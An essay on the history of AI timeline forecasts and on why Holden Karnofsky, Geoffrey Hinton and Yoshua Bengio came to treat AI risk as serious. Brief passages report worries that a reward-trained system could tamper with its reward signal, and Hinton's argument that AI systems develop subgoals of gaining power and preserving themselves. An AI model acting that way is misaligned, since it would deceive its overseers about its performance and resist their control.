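Deep learning did not produce these dates either. Enthusiasts at a 2009 conference on general AI had already estimated an even chance that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2040, and people at a 2011 conference had given 2050 for human-level AI. When Müller and Bostrom asked which research approaches might contribute most, only 40% chose neural networks, fewer than chose cognitive science. A broader group had been much more doubtful in 2006, at a conference for the fiftieth anniversary of the workshop that founded the field. In that group, 41% thought it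 would take more than 50 years for machines to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% answered "never".

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed much larger groups of people who publish at the leading AI conferences. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists four rounds, with 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024. Respondents estimate when "high-level machine intelligence" will arrive, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people.

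Each person gives three pairs of a year and a probability, such as 10% by 2030, 50% by 2060 and 90% by 2150. To turn these answers into one date, the analysts fit a smooth curve through each person's three points and then combine the curves. Both steps require judgement calls, as Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*

For the first six years, from 2016 to 2022, survey estimates of when advanced AI would arrive hardly moved, even though AlphaGo Zero, GPT-2 and GPT-3 all appeared in that time. Researchers surveyed in 2016 gave a 50% chance of it arriving by 2058. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that a separate survey in 2019 gave a date of 2060, and that people who had also answered in 2016 moved their estimate from 2062 to 2076. The 2022 round again gave 2060.

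Many EA leaders came to put AI first between about 2014 and 2017, while the average researcher's forecast stayed where it was, which is a problem for a simple version of the capability explanation. The leaders may have paid more attention to the date researchers gave for a 10% chance of advanced AI than to the date for a 50% chance. Among the most-cited authors Müller and Bostrom surveyed, the median date for a 10% chance was 2024, which both Karnofsky and the 2016 essay quoted. Someone who thinks a 10% chance of enormous harm is reason enough to act could put AI first even if the 50% date did not change. Karnofsky, though, put little weight on surveys, because he thought most people answered them without much thought.

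### Language models

OpenAI trained GPT-2 (2019) to predict the next word in text from the web. It had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and it could write coherent paragraphs. GPT-3 (2020) had much the same design but 175 billion parameters. If a user showed it a few examples of a new task, it could often do the task without further training. It got about 80% of three-digit additions right, although nobody had set out to teach it arithmetic. The gains from enlarging an existing design challenged the view that each new ability would require a new idea.

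The way language models handle meaning was another surprise. Many researchers had assumed that people would have to build the connection between words and meanings into a machine, according to an excerpt from Robert Wright's book *The God Test* in Fortune (2026). Language models start with nothing like a dictionary and learn to represent meaning as they get better at predicting words. Hinton said in a 2018 lecture that a system with no built-in linguistic knowledge works much better.

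ChatGPT, released in November 2022, was a modest technical advance on OpenAI's existing models, but it brought them to the general public. It reached a million users in five days, according to the podcast *The Last Invention*. OpenAI reported that GPT-4, released in March 2023, scored in about the top tenth of test-takers on a simulated bar exam, while the model behind ChatGPT had scored around the bottom tenth.

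In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) found that AI researchers' date for a 50% chance of machines outperforming people at every task had fallen to 2047, 13 years earlier than in the survey fourteen months before. Their estimate of when machines would be able to take over every occupation completely fell from 2164 to 2116.

The two dates are nearly 70 years apart, even though a machine that can do every task better than people should be able to do every job. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists such framing effects among the main weaknesses of expert surveys, along with the risk that enthusiasts are more likely to take part. Both problems make any single date unreliable, but they matter less for the change between 2022 and 2023, because the questions were mostly identical and both dates moved in the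 same direction.

However, AI progress alone doesn't explain the change. In the spring of 2023, thousands of people signed public warnings about AI, and Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the field's most respected figures, said they had changed their minds about the danger. Researchers who filled in the survey that October had seen both GPT-4 and their famous colleagues' reactions to it.

### Estimates from computing power

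In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, tried to calculate when transformative AI would arrive by asking how much computation it would take to train and when somebody would be able to afford it. She used biology to set a range. If a human brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, it performs about 10²⁴ by around age thirty. The nervous systems of all our ancestors performed perhaps 10⁴¹ over the course of evolution. She put most of the weight on estimates in between, based on how much training a neural network as capable as the brain might need.

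A simplified version shows how such a model produces a date:

- Suppose the training takes 10³³ operations. The largest training runs of 2020 used somewhat under 10²⁴, so the gap is a factor of about a billion.
- If developers become willing to spend a thousand times as much, a factor of a million remains.
- If the price of computation halves every two and a half years, and better methods halve the computation needed at the same rate, the total cost falls tenfold about every four years.
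- Six tenfold reductions therefore take about 25 years, which gives a date of around 2045.

Critics objected that one badly estimated number could ruin the whole project, but some numbers matter more than others. In this example, if training takes a thousand times more computation than assumed, advanced AI arrives only about twelve years later. If both halvings take five years instead of two and a half, the wait doubles from 25 years to 50.

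Cotra's median date for transformative AI was about 2050. In August 2022, a few months before ChatGPT, she moved it to about 2040. She cited the continued progress of deep learning, but some of her reasons came from further thought rather than new results. For instance, she had lowered her bar for transformative AI because an AI that could automate AI research might be enough to set off the transformation.

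In its 2017 strategy update, MIRI reported that its researchers had raised their estimate of the chance that general AI would arrive before 2035. Persuasion can hardly explain this change, since MIRI's staff already accepted the arguments about danger. Forecasters on Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit predictions, shortened their estimates even more. In 2020 their typical estimate for general AI was about fifty years away, but by early 2025 they gave it an even chance of arriving by about 2031. Some of that change may come from who was forecasting, since people choose whether to take part.

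### How a date changes the ranking of causes

Safety research done too early may be useless by the time anyone builds the system it was meant for. Expecting AI sooner therefore makes safety work more valuable now, though it does not make AI more dangerous.

Suppose again that a project would lower the chance of human extinction by 0.01 percentage points, saving 800,000 lives in expectation. It costs $1 billion and works only if transformative AI arrives within 30 years, because the research would be out of date after that. By GiveWell's estimate, the same money spent on bednets would save about 182,000 lives. Suppose a third option, a pandemic prevention programme, would save 50,000.

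| Chance that AI arrives within 30 years | Expected lives saved by AI safety | AI safety's rank among the three |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8,000 | Third |
| 10% | 80,000 | Second, behind bednets |
| 50% | 400,000 | First |

The figures for AI and pandemics are invented, but the pattern does not depend on them. Someone who had always accepted every argument about the danger of AI could still move AI safety from last place to first because their timelines changed. With these numbers, AI safety overtakes bednets when the chance reaches about 23%.

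The calculation also suggests that news about AI should have mattered most to people who cared mainly about those alive today. If each life saved by preventing extinction also makes a thousand future lives possible, AI safety beats bednets even at 1%. A committed longtermist therefore had a reason to fund AI safety in 2005, while someone focused on present lives could sensibly wait for evidence that advanced AI was close. But timelines still matter to a longtermist comparing AI with another threat to human survival, because future lives raise the value of preventing either one.

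Real forecasts span most of the range in the table. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* compares two ways of getting a probability from participants in a 2022 forecasting tournament. When asked directly about transformative AI by 2070, superforecasters (people with excellent records on world events) gave it 3.75% and experts gave it 16%. The post also put their forecasts of things like spending and computing costs into the research group Epoch AI's model of when developers could afford to train such a system. This produced 53% for superforecasters and 65% for experts. In the example above, AI safety would rank last based on the superforecasters' direct answer and first based on the model's result from their other forecasts.

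The gap does not show which figure was right. The superforecasters may not have worked out what their own assumptions implied, or they may have doubted that enough computation would produce transformative AI at all. A person could rank AI first or last as a priority depending on whether they trusted a model or a direct judgement, and that choice depends partly on argument.

Shorter timelines do not always strengthen the case for safety work. There is time to train new researchers if transformative AI is ten years away, but if it is one year away, a student who starts a doctorate now will finish too late.

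### Scoring the forecasts

In the last two years, AI has started to do things that few forecasters expected so soon. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, October 2026) compared predictions made over the previous 18 months with what had happened since. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most. AI experts had underestimated it less, while the heads of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. As a rule of thumb, Todd suggests that what these executives said would happen within six months took six to 18 months.

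| | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025; 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task, in human working time, that AI agents complete 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
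| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In AI Impacts' survey of December 2024, the median researcher expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Among expert forecasters questioned in 2025, a quarter gave an 81% chance of this by 2040 and another quarter gave only 30%. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to a Millennium Prize problem, which Todd had given a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. By October, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

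Todd blames two mistakes. First, Todd assumed that AI progress, which had sped up in 2024, would slow partway back to its earlier pace. Second, Todd misread benchmark scores. A rise from 2% to 4% looks tiny but can take as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%, so AI can seem far from passing a test for years and then improve quickly.

Todd co-founded 80,000 Hours and argued in 2025 that there was a significant chance of general AI by 2030, so he is not a neutral judge of these forecasts. The sharpest disagreement comes from AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that logs prominent public predictions. By September 2026 it had graded five predictions and found four wrong, including Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Only the prediction of a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad had come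 true. The two records mostly measure different things. The Ledger selects the most prominent claims and marks them right or wrong at a deadline, while Todd looks at how far off people were. If a company head promises something in six months and it takes 12, the Ledger counts it as a failure, while Todd counts it as a fairly good forecast.

One group was an exception to Todd's "almost everyone". Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored the forecasts of a group it describes as resembling junior AI professionals. Half of them expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, and three-quarters put the chance that it would lead to something as bad as human extinction above 10%. Their median forecasts for tests of AI research skills in 2025 were mostly accurate. People with short timelines had therefore understood something about the near future that superforecasters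 had missed, although test scores are much easier to predict than extinction.

Most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now, and Todd agrees that there have been none. This gives sceptics a serious argument, because AI has improved rapidly on tests while the economy has changed little. The reply is that a machine able to do AI research could bring the economic effects very suddenly, as in Good's intelligence explosion.

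### The estimates of late 2026

Current estimates depend largely on that possibility. In November 2026 METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI had caused around 80% of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from the forecasting group the AI Futures Project, calculates that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive model had given a less than 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

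They now expect that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. By this they mean AI that a company would rather rely on alone than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They estimated the date in several ways. Extending the recent pace of progress in a straight line gave late 2027 at the latest, extending developers' own reports of how much AI helps them gave mid-2028, and a fuller model adjusted to fit METR's estimate gave February 2027. These methods are less independent than they look, because several rely on the same few months of data from one company.

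Other forecasters are more cautious. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of such a system in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worries that some people are overreacting. In June 2026, *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* reported a median date of 2050 from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. The panel's question is stricter, since it asks when most panelists will agree that AI outperforms top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at a reasonable cost. The panel's forecast also came before METR's report.

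| Made in | Forecasters | What they were forecasting | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | Most-cited AI authors | AI that can do most professions | 2050 |
| 2016 | AI researchers | AI better than people at every task | 2058 |
| 2020 | Cotra | Transformative AI | about 2050 |
| 2022 | AI researchers | AI better than people at every task | 2060 |
| 2022 | Cotra | Transformative AI | about 2040 |
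| 2023 | AI researchers | AI better than people at every task | 2047 |
| Early 2025 | Metaculus | General AI | about 2031 |
| June 2026 | Forecasting Research Institute's panel | Agreement that general AI exists | 2050 |
| November 2026 | AI Futures Project | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |

All but the last two rows are now history, and the rows are comparable only where people were forecasting the same thing.

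METR's report had a wide effect. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and within days the news had reached the defence press, where *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) reported experts' warnings that superintelligence could arrive as soon as next year. Mowshowitz agreed with the move to shorter timelines but asked why it had come only now, when Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing a similar pace for months. Much of the evidence had been available before, but many people acted on it only when it came from someone they trusted. One likely reason is that AI companies benefit when people believe they are moving fast, whereas METR does not sell AI.

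## What changed the mind of Open Philanthropy, the movement's main funder?

Holden Karnofsky first heard the case for AI risk in 2007, publicly rejected much of it in 2012, and made it a major priority for Open Philanthropy in 2016. The organisation deliberately gave a few people a lot of say over which causes it funded, so his opinion mattered far more than an ordinary member's. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) called his shift from sceptic to advocate a major factor in the organisation's decision to take on this work. He left documents from nearly every stage, so readers can compare his later explanation with what he wrote at the time.

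### Waiting for the experts

In the year they founded GiveWell, Karnofsky and Hassenfeld met several people from the circle around Overcoming Bias, including Carl Shulman and Michael Vassar, who later ran the Singularity Institute. They pointed Karnofsky to Bostrom's argument for reducing existential risk and told him that AI was an especially important part of it. In the 2016 account that Open Philanthropy linked to from its blog, Karnofsky says he found the subject fascinating and accepted that extremely powerful AI was possible and would not necessarily share human values.

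But he felt unqualified to judge the rest of the argument, so he looked at who else believed it. Hardly anyone with relevant expertise endorsed the Singularity Institute. He supposed computer scientists had strong reasons for ignoring it that they hadn't bothered to write down. He also thought the institute's plans were unrealistic, since its staff thought they might build general AI themselves, well ahead of everyone else.

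His statements at the time fit this recollection. In a 2010 post on GiveWell's blog, he wrote that AI carried "enormous risks and upsides" and that it was a shame so many people laughed at the subject, but that he did not consider the institute a strong opportunity for donors. In an interview GiveWell published in 2011, the institute's representatives told him that Tallinn supported them. He replied that a conversation with Tallinn might push him toward changing his mind.

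Tallinn did not persuade Karnofsky when they spoke by phone in May 2011, or in the weeks of emails that followed (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011). Karnofsky said that developing safety tools so early was like trying to design Facebook before the internet was in use. Tallinn replied that he put the chance of humanity dying in an AI disaster in double digits, and compared himself to someone with a terminal disease who is trying to stay alive. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, was also on the call and thought the concept of "friendly" AI was so vague that it might not apply to whatever people eventually built.

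During the exchange, Karnofsky said he would change his mind if someone persuaded him on the substance, or if he saw a broad enough consensus among people who ought to know better than he did.

### Tools and agents

Karnofsky's main substantive disagreement with the Singularity Institute was about what kind of machine people would build. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, he illustrated his view with Google Maps, which compares possible routes, scores them and shows the best one, but does not drive the car. He called this kind of program a "tool". An "agent" would make the same calculation and then carry out the best action itself.

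Nearly all the software he knew of worked as a tool or could easily do so. He expected the same of advanced AI, and thought a very intelligent tool would be much safer than an agent. It could help people work out how to make agents safe, which would leave the institute's research with little purpose.

He had two other main objections. He thought a superintelligent agent would be more than 90% likely to bring disaster, even if its designers had tried to give it friendly goals and 100 of the world's most intelligent people had checked their reasoning. His reason was that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them first. He also thought it more than 90% likely that the institute's distinction between friendly and unfriendly goals would turn out to be meaningless or unimportant, for example because more limited AI might change the world beyond recognition before general AI arrived.

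Tallinn had already answered the tool argument in 2011. He argued that someone could turn a tool into an agent just by connecting a simple program that repeatedly asked it for the next step and then carried that step out. Karnofsky agreed that this would probably be easy, but he did not think the owner of such a powerful tool would want to let it act on its own. He worried more about people using it to take over the world. Tallinn's answer looks stronger now, because companies have turned language models into agents in much this way to sell systems that do work as well as describe it.

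Karnofsky also criticised the institute as an organisation. Someone had stolen $118,803 from it in 2009, more than a fifth of that year's budget. Muehlhauser, the institute's new director, read a draft of the critique and replied that the complaints were either correct or not yet answered in clear writing.

The critique was much harder on the institute than on its cause. Karnofsky called reducing existential risk a fairly promising area for philanthropy and planned to investigate it. He had some doubts about whether general AI was close enough to be relevant, but wrote that the case would have been strong enough to justify investment if this and a few similar questions had been the only objections. Long timelines were therefore not his main reason for holding back in 2012. He also argued against the institute's plan by predicting that even an AI with friendly goals would lead to disaster,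 which was itself a reason to fear AI.

### The objections that never came

Karnofsky moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met more people who worked in machine learning. He got the impression from friends that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in AI risk, or reluctant to discuss it for fear of seeming unserious, and did not necessarily have specific reasons for dismissing it. This gave him his first serious reason to doubt his assumption that experts had good objections they had not written down.

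He still had a low opinion of MIRI, as the Singularity Institute was by then called. In an October 2013 meeting, transcribed in *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (Steinhardt, Karnofsky and colleagues, 2014), he said that he often talked with Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, a doctoral student in computer science at Stanford, about how bad MIRI's strategy was. Three months later, in a conversation transcribed by Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky (2014), he said existential risks had "really low probabilities in general". He saw little point in separating them from other global catastrophes, since any disaster on that scale might permanently throw civilisation off course.

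He had not become a longtermist either. In the same conversation he accepted only for the sake of argument that the future was worth an enormous number of lives. In emails from early 2014, edited into a dialogue (Karnofsky, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser 2014), he admitted that GiveWell had been ambiguous about the value of the far future. He said he found his own view hard to convey, and denied that he was protecting GiveWell's image.

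Karnofsky had thought that many of MIRI's supporters relied on the argument that even a minute chance of saving the world justifies a donation. He learned from these conversations that MIRI's key staff expected to give positive reasons for much higher probabilities, such as 1% or 10%. He still had to decide whether those reasons were good.

In January 2014 his team began a "shallow investigation", a quick study to help decide whether a cause deserves more attention. They interviewed three senior computer scientists, including Stuart Russell. By June they were asking whether so few people worked on AI risk because others were justifiably confident that nothing needed doing yet, or because others were neglecting something useful. Karnofsky guessed that it was neglect, and if he was right, he hoped to make AI a priority.

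*Superintelligence* came out the following month. Karnofsky had skimmed it in advance and thought it made much the same case as MIRI, only more clearly and carefully. He expected AI researchers to ignore or attack it. Instead, it won praise from public figures, and Russell agreed that giving machines the right values was a real problem. Karnofsky found the published criticisms weak. None of the researchers he read used anything like his tool argument, and friends told him many of the book's points were new to their colleagues.

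He paused the investigation to wait for the Puerto Rico conference. Reports from it convinced him that the strong objections he had imagined did not exist. By early 2015 he accepted that giving machines the right values was a real problem. GiveWell published the results of the investigation in *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), reporting that its staff had made fairly extensive attempts to find sophisticated arguments against preparing for these risks and found the ones they had seen "largely unconvincing".

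Karnofsky had predicted that if experts had good objections to the argument, they would raise them once they had a reason to speak up. The book gave them a reason, and they raised no good objections. But he came to believe that they had hardly thought about the subject, which makes their silence weaker evidence, since busy people rarely write careful refutations of ideas they find silly. The missing objections removed his main reason for dismissing the argument, but they did not show that it was correct.

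As GiveWell interpreted the open letter that followed the conference, the signatures could only increase its concern about AI. If the signers meant to support research on losing control of AI, GiveWell considered that a reason to take the danger more seriously. If they didn't mean to support it, GiveWell concluded that the people best placed to examine the danger might not be doing so, which was also a reason to prepare. A detailed rebuttal from the same people could still have reduced its concern.

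Karnofsky also relaxed his own standard. In 2011 he had wanted a broad consensus among people who knew more than he did. Four years later he stopped waiting for one, though it still didn't exist, and relied on Russell's views, a mildly worded letter and the lack of good objections. He concluded that no academic field contained the relevant experts, and that nobody had clearly thought harder about the problem than Bostrom and MIRI's staff, which may well have been true.

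### The other causes

Karnofsky said the missing objections were the most important reason he changed his mind between 2012 and 2015. He also gave several other reasons, which fit different explanations of the movement's shift.

| What changed | Type of cause | Importance in his account |
|---|---|---|
| Strong expert objections failed to appear | How people received the argument | Most important |
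| New methods made agents look easier to build than transparent tools | Capability progress | Contributed |
| He trusted effective altruists and speculative projects more | Trust and persuasion | Contributed |
| MIRI became better run | Institutional change | Contributed |
| Transformative AI looked possible within 20 years | Capability progress, interpreted by friends | Raised AI's priority during 2015 |
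| He spent more time with effective altruists | Personal ties | Relatively minor |

The new methods were deep learning and reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns from rewards. Reinforcement learning produces systems that choose actions, so it seemed to lead more quickly to agents than to tools. Deep learning stores what a system has learned in many numbers that people can't easily interpret, which was a problem because Karnofsky's ideal tool was supposed to show its user how it had reached its answer. He had known that agents might be easier to build than tools and that AI might be hard to understand, but had thought both unlikely.

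The technical results were weaker evidence than this suggests. In 2011 he had told Tallinn that a program could learn chess by trial and error because programmers can simulate the game, but that learning general intelligence this way seemed to require a perfect simulation of the whole world. DeepMind's Atari system also learned in simulated games, so its success did not contradict him. AlphaGo first beat a professional in October 2015, too late to explain why he had accepted the risk by early that year. He said the excitement around the new methods was part of the reason. In a report that August, GiveWell still considered it plausible that advanced tools would come before advanced agents.

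His trust in effective altruists grew partly because Open Philanthropy had applied its own criteria to many problems and chosen farm animal welfare and pandemic preparedness, which effective altruists already favoured. Reading history also changed his view that people rarely do much good unless they can try something, see how it goes and adjust. He found many philanthropists and thinkers who had succeeded largely by reasoning. His best example was the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who used simple logic to defend equal rights for women and the decriminalisation of homosexuality long before most people accepted either.

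Bentham's example shows that a strange conclusion can be right, but not how often such conclusions are right, because people tend to forget the thinkers whose strange ideas went nowhere. Karnofsky knew about this bias but thought there were too many successes for it to explain them all.

He acknowledged that the changes in his thinking also reinforced one another. Once he thought effective altruists had been right about AI, he trusted them more, so he took their arguments about AI more seriously. Each step is reasonable by itself, but someone who takes both can count the same evidence twice.

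### How he reached 10%

Karnofsky did not immediately conclude that Open Philanthropy should put a lot of effort into AI. After Musk's donation and the publicity around Bostrom's book, he worried that the cause might no longer be neglected. In 2015 Open Philanthropy helped fund the Future of Life Institute's grants for AI safety research, which had attracted more than 300 applications requesting a total of nearly $100 million. During that year, Karnofsky also changed his mind about how soon advanced AI might arrive.

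In May 2016 Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more. He was fairly confident that the most thorough investigation possible would produce a figure of at least 10%, and highly confident that it would produce at least 1%.

Surveys of researchers and trends in computing power were consistent with his estimate, but he relied much more on his technical advisers. They were Amodei, Steinhardt and Chris Olah, another future co-founder of Anthropic. He described all three as close friends he had met through GiveWell and effective altruism. They worked in several steps:

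- They met three other early-career researchers at Open Philanthropy's offices, and the six of them listed "core open problems", meaning important kinds of reasoning that people can do but AI could not.
- They discussed possible ways to solve each problem. The list did not look especially long, and one solution might work for several problems. Further improvements to deep learning might solve many of them.
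- They looked for problems that would clearly take decades of trial and error, and found none. They thought that learning from unlabelled data might prove hard enough to slow the whole field down.
- Taken together, their personal estimates pointed to a chance of at least 10%.

The worry about unlabelled data was reasonable, but language models overcame much of that problem within a few years.

Karnofsky tried to show that by 10% he meant more than that he couldn't rule it out. By comparison, he gave no more than a 5% chance that meat grown from stem cells would compete with ordinary meat within 20 years, because he could name several slow steps it would require. He would have given AI a much lower figure if the list of problems had been longer and more varied, or if his advisers had been less optimistic about progress. He also looked at past predictions about AI and found at least one period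 when researchers had been far too optimistic. He thought there was a substantial chance that Open Philanthropy would have believed them.

When Karnofsky announced the estimate, other people could not easily check it, because he had published neither the list of problems nor the advisers' individual forecasts. He wrote that he did not expect to convince outsiders, since his view depended on many undocumented conversations. Open Philanthropy's evidence about AI's capabilities came partly from public results such as AlphaGo and partly from Karnofsky's friends in the field, who could tell him what obstacles remained.

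In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, another 2016 post, Karnofsky acknowledged the danger of an "echo chamber". To reduce it, his team asked to talk with 35 researchers they did not already know well, making a particular effort to find sceptics, and held 25 of these conversations. They met fewer strong sceptics than they had expected, and most of the researchers seemed broadly supportive but had not spent much time on the subject. A few prominent researchers the team suspected of being very sceptical declined to talk, so the conversations probably made the field look more sympathetic than it was.

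### Were his friends a minor factor?

Karnofsky called his changing social circle a relatively minor factor in his new opinion of effective altruists in general. He shared a house with Nick Beckstead, who had come to Open Philanthropy from Bostrom's institute and introduced him to other people's views. But he said his other housemates were not closely involved in the movement, and he otherwise had little social contact with its members outside work.

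Karnofsky's earlier documents partly support him. Amodei was already advising him in 2011. Amodei and Beckstead commented on a draft of the 2012 critique, as did Cari Tuna, who funded Open Philanthropy with her husband, Dustin Moskovitz. In 2013 Amodei and Steinhardt shared Karnofsky's low opinion of MIRI's strategy. He had several of the same friends when he was a sceptic, so friendship alone can't explain why he changed his mind.

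Friends also mattered to Karnofsky as sources of information. He learned from them that machine learning researchers had no specific objections to the argument, and later that the points in Bostrom's book were new to them. Friends also gave him his best evidence on timelines, and he singled out Shulman's reasoning as particularly impressive. Spending more time with effective altruists may have been a minor factor, but his reliance on a small network for information was clearly an important one.

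### If transformative AI had seemed further away

Karnofsky also thought that without the 10% estimate, AI would probably still have been one of Open Philanthropy's focus areas, but would not have been such a high priority. In a companion post, he made the same judgement about a more extreme case, in which the chance of transformative AI within 20 years was negligible.

On this account, he made two decisions. By early 2015 he had accepted that the risk was real, mainly because the expected objections had not appeared. In 2016 he ranked it above most other causes, which required the new estimate. Persuasion, in the broad sense that includes how other people received the argument, therefore gets most of the credit for the first decision, and capability progress gets a large part of the credit for the second. The division is not exact, because deep learning, which friends had helped him interpret,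 had already weakened his tool argument.

The estimate affected the ranking because safety work is less valuable when transformative AI is less likely to arrive soon enough for the work to matter. Karnofsky compared AI with the American policy issues that Open Philanthropy worked on, and thought the stakes of AI more than made up for the chance being only 10%.

The date also affected his biggest remaining doubt, which was whether anyone could do useful work so early. He had long suspected that the important AI methods would change completely before transformative AI arrived, making early safety research irrelevant. That was less likely if transformative AI might arrive within 20 years. He had also learned about technical problems that he thought worth working on regardless of the timeline, such as how to keep a system trained with rewards from tampering with its reward signal so that the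 signal always reports the highest possible score.

His writing before 2015 makes his judgement more believable. In 2012 he said that doubts about timing would not by themselves defeat the case. In June 2014, before he changed his mind about timelines, he already hoped to make AI a priority if experts turned out to be neglecting it. If anything, this suggests that AI might have ranked fairly high even without the 10% estimate.

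When Open Philanthropy made AI risk a priority in 2016, it did not yet know of many large grants worth making, so it mainly committed its senior staff's time, which it considered scarcer than money. It planned to review this commitment after about a year. Karnofsky's judgement was about that commitment, so we cannot infer from it how much Open Philanthropy would have given to AI safety by the 2020s.

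### How far to trust the account

Karnofsky wrote his explanation after making the decision, and he had reasons to present himself as having followed the evidence. His readers included people he now hoped to fund or work with. He said he did not feel that stubbornness or a wish to avoid low-status people had delayed him, but that he knew of no good way to check.

The earlier documents support the main outline of his account. He asked for endorsements in 2011 and listed their absence as a weakness in 2012, and in 2014 his team was trying to find out why researchers ignored the subject.

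But his emphasis changed. In 2012 he argued at length that the institute was wrong, and insisted that people could no longer dismiss his objections as a layman's misunderstandings. In 2016 he put the lack of expert support first, and presented the tool argument largely as his best guess at what the experts were thinking. He did not say whether he still believed the distinction between friendly and unfriendly goals would probably prove meaningless.

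He quoted the June 2014 passage about neglect as his own, but the post he linked to, *Potential Global Catastrophic Risk Focus Areas*, now appears under the name of his colleague Alexander Berger. This may only be a mistake on the website, and it makes little difference to the story.

Karnofsky could have changed his mind for either of two reasons and left almost the same documents. He may have waited for expert objections and become concerned when none appeared, or he may have avoided an embarrassing idea until famous people made it respectable. Either would have brought him round in late 2014 or early 2015. The June 2014 passage is the best evidence that the first explanation is closer to the truth, because he was already leaning towards concern a month before the book came out. Respectability may still have contributed to the speed of what followed.

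His account explains how the movement's main funder came to support work on AI, but it does little to explain why thousands of other people did. Few of them had heard the arguments for seven years, had staff to investigate them, or could ask leading researchers for their views. They also needed different things to persuade them. Tallinn was convinced without waiting for expert approval, while MacAskill accepted longtermism years before advances in AI led him to change his work.

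Karnofsky was a well-informed sceptic who changed his mind without hearing a fundamentally new argument. His decision may then have influenced people who, as he once had, doubted AI risk because so few credible people endorsed it. They could now see that a well-known sceptic had come to support the case after examining it for years.

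## Do arguments or demonstrations change more minds about AI risk?

Karnofsky changed his mind among friends, several of whom already took AI risk seriously. People further from the movement are a better test of how well arguments and new AI systems each persuade, especially researchers who had heard the arguments for years and continued their work as before. Two of the most eminent, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, began warning of the danger in spring 2023.

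### Hinton and Bengio

Hinton had met Bostrom, the argument's best-known academic advocate, long before. At the Royal Society in 2015, Hinton told him that he expected human-level AI "no sooner than 2070", The New Yorker reported. Hinton thought governments would use the technology to terrorise people, but he kept working on it because he found the prospect of discovery too attractive to give up.

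Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely. He told MIT Technology Review, "I have suddenly switched my views" on whether machines would become more intelligent than people (quoted in Fortune, 2023). At a conference that week, he said he used to think the danger was "way off" but now thought it was "fairly close". AI Business' *Going Beyond Sci-Fi* credits the change to large language models, above all GPT-4. He now estimated that human-level AI was five to 20 years away, though he said he had little confidence in that estimate.

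Geoffrey Hinton has described two turning points in his thinking about AI. One was that PaLM, a Google language model, could explain why a joke was funny, according to Information Age's *Geoffrey Hinton realised mankind was history when AI got the joke*. The other was a thought about how machines share what they learn. People pass on knowledge in sentences, and the listener's brain has to work out how to change its own connections. Identical copies of a neural network can send each other the changes directly. If a thousand copies each study a different subject, all of them can soon know all thousand. Hinton had long assumed that computer models were less powerful than the brain, as MIT Sloan reported, but he came to suspect that they had a better way of learning.

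In a later interview that The Singju Post transcribed, Hinton said that ChatGPT had changed the public's mind but that the point about sharing had changed his. Bostrom had published much the same point in 1998, but Hinton remained unworried for 25 years. Neural networks were then so much worse than people at vision and language that, as he put it, worrying about them getting smarter than people seemed silly. The argument seems to have become persuasive once there were machines whose knowledge was worth copying.

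Bengio had even closer contact with the arguments. He led the Montreal group where a new student had warned labmates about superhuman AI in 2013, and he had read Stuart Russell's 2019 book on controlling AI. In July 2023 he told a US Senate subcommittee that he and other leading researchers had thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but that systems like ChatGPT had persuaded them it might take only years or decades. In an essay the following month, he looked for psychological reasons why he had not acted sooner, and suggested that researchers find it hard to accept that work they are proud of could do great harm.

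These accounts fit the capability explanation well. Both men had already heard the arguments about AI risk but acted on them only when the systems improved. Bengio signed a public letter calling for a pause in AI development more than a month before Hinton left Google, so he was not simply following Hinton, although the two had known each other for decades and may have talked privately.

The systems most clearly changed when people expected human-level AI. GPT-4 could show that machines were closer to human ability than Hinton had thought, but it could not by itself show that a more capable machine would be dangerous. To explain the danger, Hinton argues that AI systems will develop subgoals of gaining power and preserving themselves, as Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* reports. Omohundro had made that argument in 2008. GPT-4 made it urgent, but without the argument Hinton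 might have seen GPT-4 simply as good news about his life's work.

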